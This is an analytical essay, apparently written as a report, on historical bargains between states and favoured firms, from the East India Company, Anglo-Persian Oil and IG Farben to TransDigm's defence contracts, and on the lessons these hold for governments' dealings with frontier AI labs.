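# What past bargains between states and national champion firms suggest for frontier AI labs

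## What a national champion bargain is and how to judge one

A national champion is a firm that a state favours over competitors because it considers the firm's success a national interest. Governments have treated trading companies, oil producers, telephone networks and aircraft makers this way, and some now treat artificial intelligence (AI) developers similarly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) lists several forms of such favour: subsidies, government purchases, access to credit, exemptions from competition law, arranged mergers and opposition to foreign takeovers.

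The firm usually takes on duties in return. This exchange is a bargain, whether the two sides sign a contract or have only an informal understanding, and it has up to four parts. The state gives protection. The firm owes an obligation, which can be supply, spare capacity, secrecy, research or obedience in war. A monitor checks that the firm keeps its side. An exit is a way to end or renegotiate the arrangement, such as an expiry date, a second supplier or a break-up.

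The OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026) includes a small American example, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement. It has all four parts but covers a group of shipping lines instead of a single champion.

- Protection: the carriers may share information and coordinate their ships with limited immunity from antitrust law, the American name for competition law.
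- Obligation: they provide sea transport for US military deployments.
- Monitor: the Justice Department reviews the agreement in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal competition authority.
- Exit: the agreement needs periodic renewal, and its current term runs through 2029.

### What happens when a part is missing

Suppose an air force needs 1,000 fuel valves a year and only one firm makes them. The firm spends $3 million on a production line that can make nothing else. Spread over ten years, the line adds $300 to the cost of each valve, on top of $700 for labour and materials. The state and the firm agree on a price of $1,100 a valve for five years, after which they will set a new one. The state promises to buy from nobody else in that time, and the firm promises to deliver the valves and keep some capacity idle for wartime. State auditors may read the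 firm's accounts and inspect the idle capacity. After five years, the state may give the valve drawings to another manufacturer.

Now suppose the buyer has no auditors. In year six the firm asks for $1,800 a valve and blames the price of steel. The buyer cannot check this, but it can threaten to switch to a second manufacturer that would charge $1,200. Testing the new valve would cost $2 million, or $400 for each of the 5,000 valves still to come. The second manufacturer's valves would therefore cost the buyer $1,600 each, so the original firm cannot get more than that. The idle capacity is at greater risk, because the firm saves money by letting it decay and nobody would find out until there was a war.

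Auditors can prove that a valve costs $1,000 to make, but if only one firm makes it, the air force can't buy it elsewhere. Unless the law lets someone set the price, the firm can charge anything up to what a working aircraft is worth to the air force.

The state can also take advantage of a firm that cannot easily leave the bargain. The production line is useless to any other customer, so if the firm has no right to compensation on cancellation, the state can offer only $750 in year six. The firm is better off accepting than closing, because $750 still covers labour and materials. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that anticipates such treatment will invest less or ask for more protection at the start.

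TransDigm, an American maker of specialised aircraft parts, was not a national champion, but its dealings with the US Department of Defense (DoD) show how a sole supplier can resist a government buyer. It was the only manufacturer of 39 of the 47 parts in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019). Buyers asked for cost data on 16 of the 47 contracts that the auditors reviewed in detail, and TransDigm refused 15 times. The law required suppliers to certify their costs only on contracts above a threshold, then $750,000, and nearly all the orders were smaller. Buyers could either pay TransDigm's price or go without the part, and at least five said they needed it too urgently to wait. Competitive bidding did little to help, because the other bidders mostly planned to buy the parts from TransDigm and resell them.

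When the auditors later examined TransDigm's costs, they found profits of 17 to 4,451 percent on 112 of 113 contracts. The other contract earned 11 percent and was the only one the buyer had priced using cost data. One contract is weak evidence, and the auditors themselves set 15 percent as the limit for reasonable profit. Still, the buyers had followed the purchasing rules throughout, which suggests that the weakness was in the rules.

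The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) found at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 150 further contracts and noted that audits had reported the same problem for 23 years. Pentagon officials had proposed legislation to get the data they needed, but Congress left it out of the defence act for fiscal 2021. Congress has since narrowed the duty to certify costs by raising the threshold, by then $2.5 million, to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Below that threshold, buyers may still ask for other data, but TransDigm mostly refused such requests.

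### Four yardsticks

A bargain affects accountability, safety culture, innovation and capture as well as price. When the product is dangerous, these effects matter at least as much as price. Judging each one requires evidence that an outsider can observe.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the firm and the forum is someone outside it. The evidence of accountability is records handed over, questions answered, and then fines, refunds, lost contracts or dismissals. TransDigm was accountable in every respect except consequences. The DoD Office of Inspector General eventually obtained cost data for 152 of the 153 contracts in its second sample and judged the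 prices excessive, but it could recommend only that buyers seek a voluntary refund.

Safety culture is the set of habits that determine whether people report dangers and whether managers act on the reports. The best-known definition comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which describes it as values and behaviours that put safety ahead of competing goals. The NRC's *Traits of a Positive Safety Culture* is more useful to a historian because some of the traits it lists, such as the prompt correction of known problems, leave evidence. The NRC also wants workplaces where employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Relevant evidence therefore includes how long known defects went uncorrected, whether production continued after a warning, and what happened to the people who gave it. Accident counts are a poor guide because serious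 accidents are rare even in careless organisations. Counts of staff reports are also ambiguous, since they can rise because there are more hazards or because staff are less afraid to report them.

Patents and research budgets mostly measure how much effort a firm puts into innovation. Better evidence is whether the protected firm introduced a technology before or after unprotected firms were selling it elsewhere. It also matters whether the idea came from the champion or a newcomer, and whether other firms could use it.

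Capture is the hardest of the four to establish. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, defines it as the consistent steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Because people disagree about the public interest, he suggests judging policy against the statute, by asking whether it has drifted from what the legislature intended. Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, where regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where it does net harm. They suspect strong capture is far less common.

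A firm getting its way does not prove regulatory capture, since a regulator may agree with a firm because the firm is right. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Moss and Carpenter's work in the New Rambler Review, argues that one has to show regulators abandoning the public interest at industry's behest. Moss and Carpenter themselves admit that probably no case meets this standard without controversy. Good evidence would be a decision that departs from the statute, benefits the firm, and follows pressure from the firm that is documented in surviving letters or drafts. Rulers also bend firms to their own ends. The evidence for that is managers dismissed for refusing orders, or owners who opposed production on the record and carried it out under threat.

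### Why states protect firms

One reason is scale. The OECD accepts in its 2026 paper that when a product takes many years and a lot of money to develop, larger firms or more concentrated markets may be better able to raise funds, absorb risk and keep investing. Another reason is secrecy, because each additional supplier means more people who know the design and more sites to guard. Security clearances keep out many would-be bidders anyway.

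States also want assured supply from a domestic producer that will still be there in a crisis, even if peacetime orders would not sustain it. For this reason, the Israeli government exempted arrangements over offshore gas fields from competition law in 2015. Israel's Supreme Court upheld the exemption, accepting that reliable domestic energy was a security interest while acknowledging the harm to competition. Many states reason similarly about firms they own. In OECD evidence from 56 jurisdictions, 84 percent cited national security or strategic interests to justify continued state ownership.

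Fear of a foreign rival often wins a national champion the most political support, especially if a government backs the rival. Officials can test whether the threat is real. When the train makers Siemens and Alstom wanted to merge, they pointed to large Chinese competitors. The European Commission looked for signs that Asian suppliers would soon win signalling contracts in Europe, concluded that they were unlikely to become credible bidders within five years, and blocked the merger in 2019.

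Economists have generally been unimpressed by the case for national champions. In *Industrial Policy for National Champions*, Falck, Gollier and Woessmann (2011) found it difficult to make a general case on purely economic grounds and thought such policies were best understood in political terms. That leaves security as the main argument a government might still make for them.

### Competition as a source of security

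The OECD's 2026 paper, a background note by its secretariat for competition authorities, disputes even that ground. Part of its argument concerns the same problem the air force had with its valves. A state with several suppliers can move its orders when one of them fails, and the OECD points out that a merger that removes an independent supplier of a critical input leaves buyers more exposed to disruption. The secretariat also judges that competition is, on balance, better for sustained technical progress than protection from it. An incumbent without rivals may hold back a better technology to protect its existing business, so the country gets the invention late even if the champion made it.

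Scale also does not require a monopoly. If a firm lacks money for a large project, a government can help finance it or allow joint research, while leaving the firm's rivals in place. If foreign subsidies are the problem, the government can act against them. Protection is also hard to withdraw. Several jurisdictions long exempted shipping lines from competition law so that they could coordinate through groups called conferences, on the grounds that this kept maritime transport reliable. The lines persistently used the conferences to coordinate prices, and some jurisdictions, including the European Union, eventually abolished the exemption.

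The OECD concedes that state direction produced large advances in early space exploration, where governments needed to build a capability quickly and on a huge scale, but it doubts that this approach works in general. It also warns that both firms and governments may invoke security for other purposes. The American case against the chip designer Qualcomm shows how hard such claims are to assess. The FTC sued Qualcomm for monopolisation, and the Departments of Defense and Energy told the court that a weaker Qualcomm could harm national security because of its role in 5G mobile networks. The FTC replied that such arguments had no place in an antitrust case. An appeals court found for Qualcomm in 2020 on ordinary competition grounds, so the security claim was never tested.

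The reasoning about supply is sound wherever a second supplier is feasible, even though a competition secretariat can be expected to favour competition. The larger gap is in safety, because the arguments show that several suppliers make a shortage less likely, but not whether several firms racing to build a dangerous technology would take more care than one.

### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out research across many fields. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western examples. There are few of them because training such a model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce researchers. Governments want the models for defence, intelligence, industry and digital infrastructure, and the OECD notes that many now treat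 leadership in AI as a core part of national security. Since governments do not build comparable models themselves, they depend on the companies that do, which is why Washington and the labs have been making each other offers. The OECD also sees a security risk if a few firms come to control the computing power, data, chips or energy that everybody else needs. Unlike the valve maker, the labs compete with one another and sell mostly to private customers, so a state has alternatives that the air force lacked, and a lab can survive the loss of a government contract.

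### What past cases can show

According to the background note for the 2009 OECD roundtable, advocates of national champions point to Embraer, the aircraft maker that Brazil's government founded in 1969 and supported with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and to Hyundai, which Korea's government subsidised at every step of its diversification. Sceptics point to champions that failed, often because politicians made their business decisions. Both sides pick firms that people remember for how they turned out and omit those that had the same help but middling results, so their examples can't show how often protection works. This selection problem is worse for security bargains, because many of the files stay secret and what becomes public tends to be either a scandal or an official success story.

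Outcomes also have many causes. Korea grew exceptionally fast while its government nurtured chosen industries, but wages, schooling and export markets were changing over the same decades. According to the OECD, the same policy created distortions that eventually undermined the fundamentals of the economy, so how successful it looks depends partly on the year the assessment ends. There is also no control group, since nobody can observe how Brazil would have developed if it had never founded Embraer.

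Analogies with AI are also difficult because a lab's product changes within months and a thief could copy it, unlike a shipyard. An old case is most useful when its mechanism depends on something the two situations share. The valve maker could overcharge because its costs were hidden and its customer had no alternative, and the same would be true of a software maker in that position. A lesson that depends on the slow pace of shipbuilding probably would not apply to AI.

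The best available evidence comes from comparing firms or plants in the same industry that had similar protection but different overseers. Such comparisons hold much else constant, including the technology, the country, the period and often the customer. If the plants with a strong outside monitor kept better records, fixed faults sooner and punished fewer whistleblowers, protection alone cannot explain the difference. TransDigm's contracts allow a small comparison of this kind, because one supplier sold to the same buyers but had a legal duty to disclose costs on only some orders. The American nuclear industry allows a much larger one, because weapons plants and power stations both had government protection against liability but answered to different overseers.

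Even these comparisons are not experiments, because governments do not assign oversight at random. They tend to send inspectors where an accident has already happened or where the work is most dangerous, which makes strict oversight look less effective than it is. Oversight can also look more effective than it is, if the plants that accept inspectors most readily were already careful.

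## The East India Company and Anglo-Persian Oil in the service of the British state, 1600–1954

Britain controlled the East India Company through a charter, a grant of privileges that the Crown, and later Parliament, could rewrite or decline to renew. It controlled the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, by buying a majority of the shares in 1914 and putting two directors on the board. A shareholding gives the state a say at any time, at least in principle, whereas most of its leverage under a charter comes when the charter is due for renewal.

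### The price of a monopoly

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan for fifteen years. A voyage could take two years or more, and the Portuguese and Dutch defended their Asian trade with guns, so the merchants wanted some assurance that latecomers would not share the proceeds. The Crown collected customs duties and gained a presence in Asia without paying for it.

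The Company's obligations grew over time. It lent the state money and shipped saltpetre, which makes up about three quarters of gunpowder, from India. A charter of 1693 obliged it to supply the Crown with 500 tons of saltpetre a year. From the mid-eighteenth century it also kept a large army, and the Crown used Company troops on expeditions as far away as Manila, Egypt and Java.

The Crown did not keep its side of the bargain for long. James I licensed a rival trader in 1604. His charter of 1609 had no expiry date, but he could withdraw it on three years' notice. In 1624 he proposed to become a shareholder, but the directors declined, arguing that nobody could be in partnership with a king. Charles I licensed another group of competitors in 1635. In 1640 he took the Company's stock of pepper on credit, sold it for cash and never repaid the debt in full.

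Parliament was a more reliable partner but an expensive one. In 1698, when the state was heavily in debt after a war with France, Parliament gave the trade to a new company that lent the state £2 million at 8 percent. The old and new companies competed for some years and then merged, and in 1708 the merged company lent another £1.2 million without interest to secure its position. In 1730 it paid £200,000 and accepted a lower interest rate on its loans in return for an extension. In 1744, with Britain at war again, it lent a further £1 million for another extension, although its existing term had more than twenty years to run. By then the state owed the Company £4.2 million, and Parliament could end the monopoly only by giving notice and repaying the debt.

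Bogart (2015), in *There can be no Partnership with the King*, argues that these renegotiations, together with political instability and the state's weak finances, held the Company back as late as the mid-eighteenth century. To test this, he relates these factors to the Company's investment in shipping tonnage. Tonnage is a sensible measure because an owner who fears losing the monopoly before a ship has paid for itself will order fewer ships. This is the hold-up problem that the valve maker faced with the air force. The test is imperfect because wars also sank ships and closed markets, which would have reduced tonnage even under a secure charter. Still, the record of renegotiation shows that the state had frequent opportunities to examine the Company's conduct and mostly used them to raise money.

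### Bengal and the rescue of 1773

In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The following year Robert Clive, a Company officer, recaptured it, conspired with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj ud-Daulah's generals, and defeated Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey. The Company then put Mir Jafar on the throne, and Clive and other officers took personal fortunes in presents from him. In 1765, after further fighting, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026) points out that Clive had no mandate from the directors to acquire this power. Letters took about six months to reach London, so neither the directors nor ministers could have stopped him in time.

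Ministers responded by asking for a share. From 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave the government a financial stake in Bengal's taxes. A famine that began in Bengal two years later killed millions of people, and the Company went on collecting land tax with very little relief.

The Company still ran short of money. It had paid dividends of up to 12.5 percent from revenue that its armies were using up, and its warehouses were full of unsold tea. When a London bank failed in June 1772 and credit became scarce, the Company could no longer pay its customs duties or its debts to the Bank of England. By then it was too important to the public finances for Parliament to let it fail, so in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, capped its dividend until it repaid the loan, and passed two more laws.

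The first was the Tea Act, which let the Company ship tea directly to the American colonies free of British duty and sell it through agents it chose. This undercut colonial merchants and smugglers, so the merchants bore some of the cost of the rescue though they had no part in the bargain. In December 1773 protesters threw a cargo of the tea into Boston harbour.

The second was the Regulating Act, Parliament's first serious attempt to supervise the Company in India. It required the directors to send correspondence about revenue to the Treasury and correspondence about civil and military affairs to a secretary of state. The Act also banned officials from accepting presents, set up a Supreme Court at Calcutta, and appointed Warren Hastings governor-general of Bengal with a council of four.

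Ministers could now read the letters but could not change the orders sent back. The council could outvote Hastings and often did, so Bengal's government spent years in internal disputes. Enforcing the ban on presents depended on evidence from India, often from people with reason to fear the officials concerned. The loan also worked against reform. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that Hastings had to maximise revenue to help repay it, so the government was trying to curb abuses in tax collection while relying on the taxes.

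### Why abuses outlasted the reforms

Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers new power over the Company through a Board of Control. The Board's six privy councillors could read the Company's papers on government, war and revenue and rewrite its orders on those subjects. The Act declared schemes of conquest contrary to the nation's policy and forbade the governor-general to start a war without authority from London, except in defence. The directors kept control of the Company's trade and, more importantly, the right to appoint its officials.

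The exception for defence was broad enough to allow wars of expansion. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought a series of them and justified them as protection against France and its allies. London eventually recalled him but kept most of the territory he conquered. Attempts to hold individual officials accountable were no more effective. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, and the Lords acquitted him of every charge in 1795, after a trial that began in 1788. Parliament had also required officials returning from India to declare their fortunes on oath, but repealed that rule in 1786, before it could have had much effect.

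The charter's expiry dates worked better. From 1793 Parliament renewed the charter for twenty years at a time, and before each renewal its committees called witnesses and published Company records. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants and required the Company to keep separate accounts for its trade and its territory, which let outsiders see whether taxes were subsidising trade. The Act of 1833 ended the Company's remaining monopoly, on tea and trade with China, and made the Company stop trading altogether.

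These were large gains for British merchants and tea drinkers, but they did little for the Company's Indian subjects, who had no vote. The Company ruled India for another quarter of a century, and its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent from Indian taxes. It also kept its monopoly on Bengal opium, which it auctioned to private traders who smuggled it into China. Company rule ended only after a revolt that began among its own soldiers in 1857. The following year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown, which kept the opium monopoly. Some abuses survived every reform because the state wanted the revenue as much as the Company did.

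### Adam Smith's objection and its revival

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, three years after the rescue. His main objection to the Company was that it was both a ruler and a merchant, and the two roles conflicted. A ruler gains when the population prospers, so it should want imports to be cheap and local produce to sell for a good price, whereas a merchant wants to buy the produce cheaply and sell the imports at high prices. In Smith's words, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Company treated the role of sovereign as "but an appendix to that of the merchant". Smith still thought a temporary monopoly could be a reasonable reward for merchants who risked their own money to open a dangerous new trade, much as a patent rewards an inventor.

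The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, uses Smith's criticism against state shareholdings in strategic firms, such as the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership of half of the leading AI companies. It argues that a government with a financial interest in one firm will be tempted to favour it in procurement, antitrust, export licences and permits, and that managers will then spend more effort on politics and less on customers.

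The Institute concedes that AI labs govern no territory but says that the underlying confusion of roles is similar. The concession weakens its argument more than it allows, because the Company's worst conduct depended on soldiers, courts and the power to tax people who had no way to leave, while a lab's customers can cancel their subscriptions. The remaining argument concerns the government's conflict of interest, which was real in 1773, when the Treasury was regulating a company whose revenue it needed. But that conflict came from loans and annual payments, since the state never had a controlling shareholding in the East India Company. The case is therefore evidence against a government depending financially on a firm it regulates, not against shareholding in particular.

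Another reply is that a government can be a passive shareholder, as the Trump administration can say it is in Intel. The Institute answers that managers want to please both shareholders and regulators, so when one institution is both, "passivity becomes a legal fiction", and that a later government may be less restrained. The East India Company's history cannot settle whether a state shareholder can stay passive. Anglo-Persian is a much better test, because the state owned most of it and promised in writing not to interfere in its management.

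### Why the Navy bought an oil company

In 1901 the British financier William Knox D'Arcy obtained a sixty-year concession from the Shah of Persia (now Iran) to look for oil in most of the country. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, he paid £20,000 in cash and £20,000 in shares and promised the Persian government 16 percent of annual profits. His engineers struck a rich well in 1908, and investors formed the Anglo-Persian Oil Company the next year.

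The Royal Navy was converting ships from coal to oil. In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the Navy, asked Parliament to approve buying a controlling interest in Anglo-Persian. His speech, recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), is mostly about price. He said that in a war, high prices would attract oil from every friendly or neutral country so long as Britain controlled the sea, and that the Navy had a large reserve. He was worried about peacetime prices, because oil-fired warships could not go back to coal and two groups, Standard Oil in America and Royal Dutch-Shell elsewhere, dominated the supply. The Navy was already paying more than double what it had paid a few years before.

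The government had first planned only a long supply contract. Ministers then reasoned that a large naval contract would make Anglo-Persian much more valuable, and that the state might as well share in the gain. They also feared that Shell would absorb the company if they did nothing. Under the contract, Anglo-Persian would supply somewhat less than half of the Navy's oil. Churchill wanted to keep buying the rest elsewhere, with the option of taking more from Persia whenever other sellers charged too much. This would create the second supplier that the air force lacked in the valve example. Members of Parliament who knew the industry disputed that it was necessary, and one said that at least half a dozen independent companies in Trinidad would welcome government help. Churchill replied that Trinidad could not meet the Navy's demand.

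The government invested £2.2 million in Anglo-Persian. The Spectator (1914) reported that £2 million went into ordinary shares and nearly all the rest into debentures, a form of secured loan. Encyclopaedia Iranica gives the state's holding as 53 percent. Churchill promised that the £2 million would pay for a pipeline, storage and other development, and would not be used to buy out existing investors. The Abadan refinery, which had opened in 1912 with a capacity of 120,000 tons a year, grew into the largest in the world. State money clearly helped, although Shell would presumably also have developed such a rich field.

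### A veto and a promise not to use it

The government gained the right to appoint two directors, either of whom could veto any decision of the board. The other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, the department that ran the Navy. On 20 May 1914 the Treasury sent the company a letter about how it would use this power, and Hansard (1929) gives the full text. The government would use the veto only on general policy, and the letter offered four examples:

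- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy;
- a sale of the business or a change in its status;
- control of new exploration and the siting of wells;
- sales of oil to foreigners, or long contracts with others that might endanger the Navy's supply.

Otherwise the government would interfere as little as possible in the company's commercial affairs and would consider its financial interests. The Treasury called this an assurance and refused to make it a binding agreement, so the state gave up no legal rights.

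The letter remained unpublished for fifteen years, until the government released it in March 1929 to explain why it would not force the company to cut petrol prices in Britain. Officials had compared British prices with those abroad and found them no higher than world levels. They may well have been right, but the government was also the company's largest shareholder, and MPs asked how it had checked the companies' figures. Churchill, who had bought control of the company to protect the Navy from high prices, was by then Chancellor of the Exchequer in a government that would not use that control to lower prices for motorists.

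There is no sign that the government ever used its veto during this bargain. In 1965 the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told MPs that governments had kept very close contact with the company but had "never interfered formally in its affairs" (Hansard, 1965). A veto would surely count as formal interference. An unused veto can still have effects, since directors may drop a plan they expect the government to block, and nobody outside the boardroom would know.

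Outsiders learned very little. In 1914 Churchill would not tell MPs the maximum price the Navy could pay (Hansard 1914). When an MP asked for a statement on the investment in 1918, the Chancellor referred him to the company's own annual reports (Hansard 1918). In 1928 the Admiralty declined to say what share of its oil came from the company (Hansard 1928). The two government directors had a duty to report to ministers, but Parliament could not see what they reported. In Bovens's terms, ministers were the forum to which the company answered, and they explained almost nothing to anyone else.

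### What the Navy paid

Ministers kept the price per ton secret. Churchill told Parliament only that it would move on a sliding scale tied to the company's profits. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes a thirty-year contract at substantially reduced prices. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1924) that the shareholding had given the Navy oil at prices the big oil groups did not dictate. An MP quoted in Hansard's *Oil Supplies* put the saving during the First World War at £7.5 million, a figure the minister neither confirmed nor disputed. If it is right, the wartime saving alone was more than three times the state's investment.

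Some of that saving came from Persia. Suppose the Navy got a discount of £100. The company's profit would fall by £100, and Persia, which received 16 percent of profits, would lose £16. If the company would otherwise have paid out the remaining £84 as dividends, the British government would lose about £45 and private shareholders about £39. Ignoring tax, the British state as a whole would be about £55 better off, at the expense of private investors and the Persian government. Churchill had told the Commons that the state would recover in profits what it lost in price, but Persia, which owned the oil, had no such way to recover its loss.

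The definition of profit caused further trouble. A conference paper on the company's expansion, *Attempting to Reconcile the Irreconcilable?*, describes how its subsidiaries manipulated the prices they charged one another to reduce tax. As the company became more complex, Tehran found it harder to check the 16 percent it was owed. During the First World War the company had also withheld royalties, claiming that Persia owed it £614,000 for an attack on its pipeline. A British Treasury official, Sydney Armitage-Smith, investigated and found the company at fault. It dropped the claim and paid £1 million to settle the arrears in 1920, but the accompanying reinterpretation of the concession favoured the company. *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, a volume published by the British Foreign Office's historians, notes that the Persian government lacked the strength to challenge it for much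 of the 1920s.

### How ownership shaped the Iranian crisis

In 1932 Anglo-Persian told Iran that it would receive a royalty of £366,782 for the previous year. The company paid Britain nearly £1 million in income tax for the same period. Iran cancelled the concession, and the British government took the dispute to the League of Nations on the company's behalf. Iran and the company then agreed on a new concession, which reduced the area and guaranteed Iran at least £750,000 a year but extended the term by 32 years, to 1993.

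The gap persisted from 1933 to 1948, when the company earned net profits of £115.2 million and paid £118.3 million in British tax, while Iran received £69.4 million (Painter and Brew, 2023, *The Oil Issue in Iran*). The company, renamed Anglo-Iranian in 1935, also bribed Iranian members of parliament and newspaper editors. In 1950, 80 percent of its unskilled workers had no company housing, while its British staff had swimming pools and tennis courts.

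In 1949 Iran's finance minister asked for half of the profits, on the model of a recent agreement in Venezuela. The British government encouraged the company to offer better terms within the framework of the 1933 concession, but the company saw little reason to do so. Its chairman, Sir William Fraser, held the Iranian negotiators in contempt. The company raised the royalty from four to six shillings a ton, increased some other payments and rejected most of Iran's remaining demands. Painter and Brew also point out that British law, unlike American law, gave no credit for taxes paid to foreign governments. An equal split would therefore have cost Anglo-Iranian more than it would have cost an American company. A British credit would have reduced that cost, but the Treasury would have lost tax revenue.

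This episode counts against the Competitive Enterprise Institute's argument. The government, the company's majority shareholder, wanted a more generous offer and the managers resisted, so they were evidently not in the habit of pleasing it. The veto was of little use because it let the government block a decision but not force an offer. The government did have other means. Churchill had said in 1914 that it could appoint a majority of the directors, and relations with Iran plainly fell under the foreign policy matters in the Treasury's letter. But decades of restraint had made such a step hard to imagine. Once the dispute became about ownership, the government's financial interest also put it on the company's side.

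Iran's parliament, the Majlis, blocked the new terms in July 1949. American oil companies then agreed to an equal split with Saudi Arabia, which made Anglo-Iranian's offer look even worse. In March 1951 an assassin killed the prime minister, Ali Razmara, and within days the Majlis passed a bill to nationalise the oil industry. On 12 April, after the vote, the Treasury wrote to the company to ask for consultation "in good time" about developments in Iran, but said that it saw no need to amend the letter of 1914 (Hansard, 1977).

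Mohammad Mosaddeq, the leader of the nationalisation movement, became prime minister later that month. Rohan Butler, the Foreign Office historian who wrote a secret report on the crisis, called Abadan the greatest single British investment overseas. *A Splutter of Musketry* (Speller, 2003) notes that the company's profits and taxes also brought the government scarce foreign currency. The cabinet considered using force to hold the refinery but decided against it. On 3 October a warship evacuated the last 280 or so British staff (Beck, 2006, *The Lessons of Abadan and Suez for British Foreign Policymakers*).

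In July 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's case against Iran, because the concession was a contract between Iran and a foreign company, not a treaty between states. Majority ownership of the company had drawn the British government into the dispute without making it a party to the concession. Britain meanwhile used threats and a blockade to keep Iranian oil off foreign markets. In August 1953 an operation by American and British intelligence helped overthrow Mosaddeq. Iran's oil remained nationalised in name, but from 1954 an international consortium ran the industry. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, received 40 percent of the consortium, American companies received another 40 percent, and Iran agreed to pay about £25 million in compensation.

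The shareholding had been very successful financially for Britain. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Iran received £118 million for 338 million tons of oil between 1912 and 1951, or about seven shillings a ton. The British government received £49 million in dividends and £175 million in tax over the same period, almost twice Iran's total. This income gave the government a strong reason not to scrutinize the company too closely, even as Iranians increasingly resented its terms.

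Officials later acknowledged part of the failure. According to FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022), Butler's 1962 report blamed complacent thinking by both the company and government officials, a weak Labour government, Britain's loss of military reach after leaving India, and American interference. In November 1952, an MP had already suggested that better information might have averted some of the trouble and asked what the government's directors had reported about Iran. The minister refused to say, but he told the House that the state owned about 56 percent of the ordinary shares and appointed only two of the twelve directors (Hansard, 1952).

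Richard Stokes, who had led an unsuccessful British mission to Tehran during the crisis, asked in 1955 whether competent and independent government directors might have made a difference. The Chancellor, R. A. Butler, did not really answer. He told MPs that the government did not interfere in the company's commercial management, had no figures on how often it had voted its shares, and did not want to sell them because they had been "extremely profitable" (Hansard, 1955). The 1914 arrangement therefore survived the loss of Abadan intact. The state's holding had fallen to 48.2 percent by 1974 (Hansard, 1974), and later governments sold most of the remainder between 1977 and 1987, largely to raise money.

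## Wartime bargains with industry in Germany and the United States, 1933–1957

The British government owned most of Anglo-Persian but seldom used its power over the company. The Nazi government came to control the materials, labour and building permits that IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, depended on, so it did not need to own the company. Six chemical firms had merged to form IG Farben in 1925. By 1942 it employed 187,700 people, according to US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the judgment in the case against the company's managers.

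### A guaranteed price for synthetic petrol

IG Farben could make petrol from coal by hydrogenation, which combines coal with hydrogen under high pressure, but imported oil was much cheaper. Prosecutors at Nuremberg said the company had lost more than 300 million reichsmarks on the process before December 1933, about half of its nominal share capital. Heinrich Bütefisch, the company's fuel expert, replied that the real loss was half that, because the company had earned back about 150 million from patents and know-how. His testimony appears in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*.

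The Nazi press had been attacking the synthetic oil programme, and in 1932 Bütefisch and a colleague went to see Hitler, who assured them that the attacks would stop. After the Nazis took power, State Secretary Gottfried Feder asked whether the company could make more petrol. According to testimony in Mazal Library, Bütefisch told him that for financial reasons the company had to limit output at its Leuna plant to 100,000 tons.

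The contract of 14 December 1933 removed the financial obstacle. IG Farben agreed to expand Leuna's capacity to 350,000 tons a year, and in return the state guaranteed a price and a volume of sales. The company had to hand over any surplus above an agreed profit. For example, if the guaranteed price, profit included, were 18 pfennigs a litre, the state would owe the company 4 pfennigs a litre when petrol sold for 14, and the company would owe the state 2 when it sold for 20.

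Over ten years IG Farben paid the state about 91 million reichsmarks, or roughly 85 million net of what it had received in the early years. Bütefisch offered these payments as evidence that the contract had been unprofitable, but conceded under cross-examination that they came on top of the guaranteed profit. BASF's *Who we are*, a history by one of the successor companies, says the agreement secured a highly unprofitable business.

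As procurement, this bargain was fairly careful. It specified what the state would get and capped IG Farben's profit, which the Pentagon never managed to do with TransDigm. But it also committed the firm to a product that was not viable without the regime's policy of self-sufficiency.

### How the company became dependent

In 1936 Carl Krauch, a member of IG Farben's managing board, took a team from the company into a new state agency for raw materials, which was meant to replace imports the military needed with synthetic products. According to the Fritz Bauer Institute's *I.G. Farben and the Buna-Monowitz Concentration Camp*, the regime's requirements matched IG Farben's investment plans and research. Hermann Göring, who ran the rearmament programme known as the Four Year Plan, later made Krauch his plenipotentiary for chemical production. Krauch went on leave from IG Farben but kept his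 positions and salary there.

IG Farben was losing control of its spending, even though it seemed to have captured the ministry because one of its own directors helped set the state's orders. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, describes a cash crisis in 1938–39, when new plants for rearmament threatened to exhaust the company's reserves. The chairman, Hermann Schmitz, announced economies but could not enforce them. Several division heads had state support for their expansion plans and cared more about those plans than about the company's overall finances.

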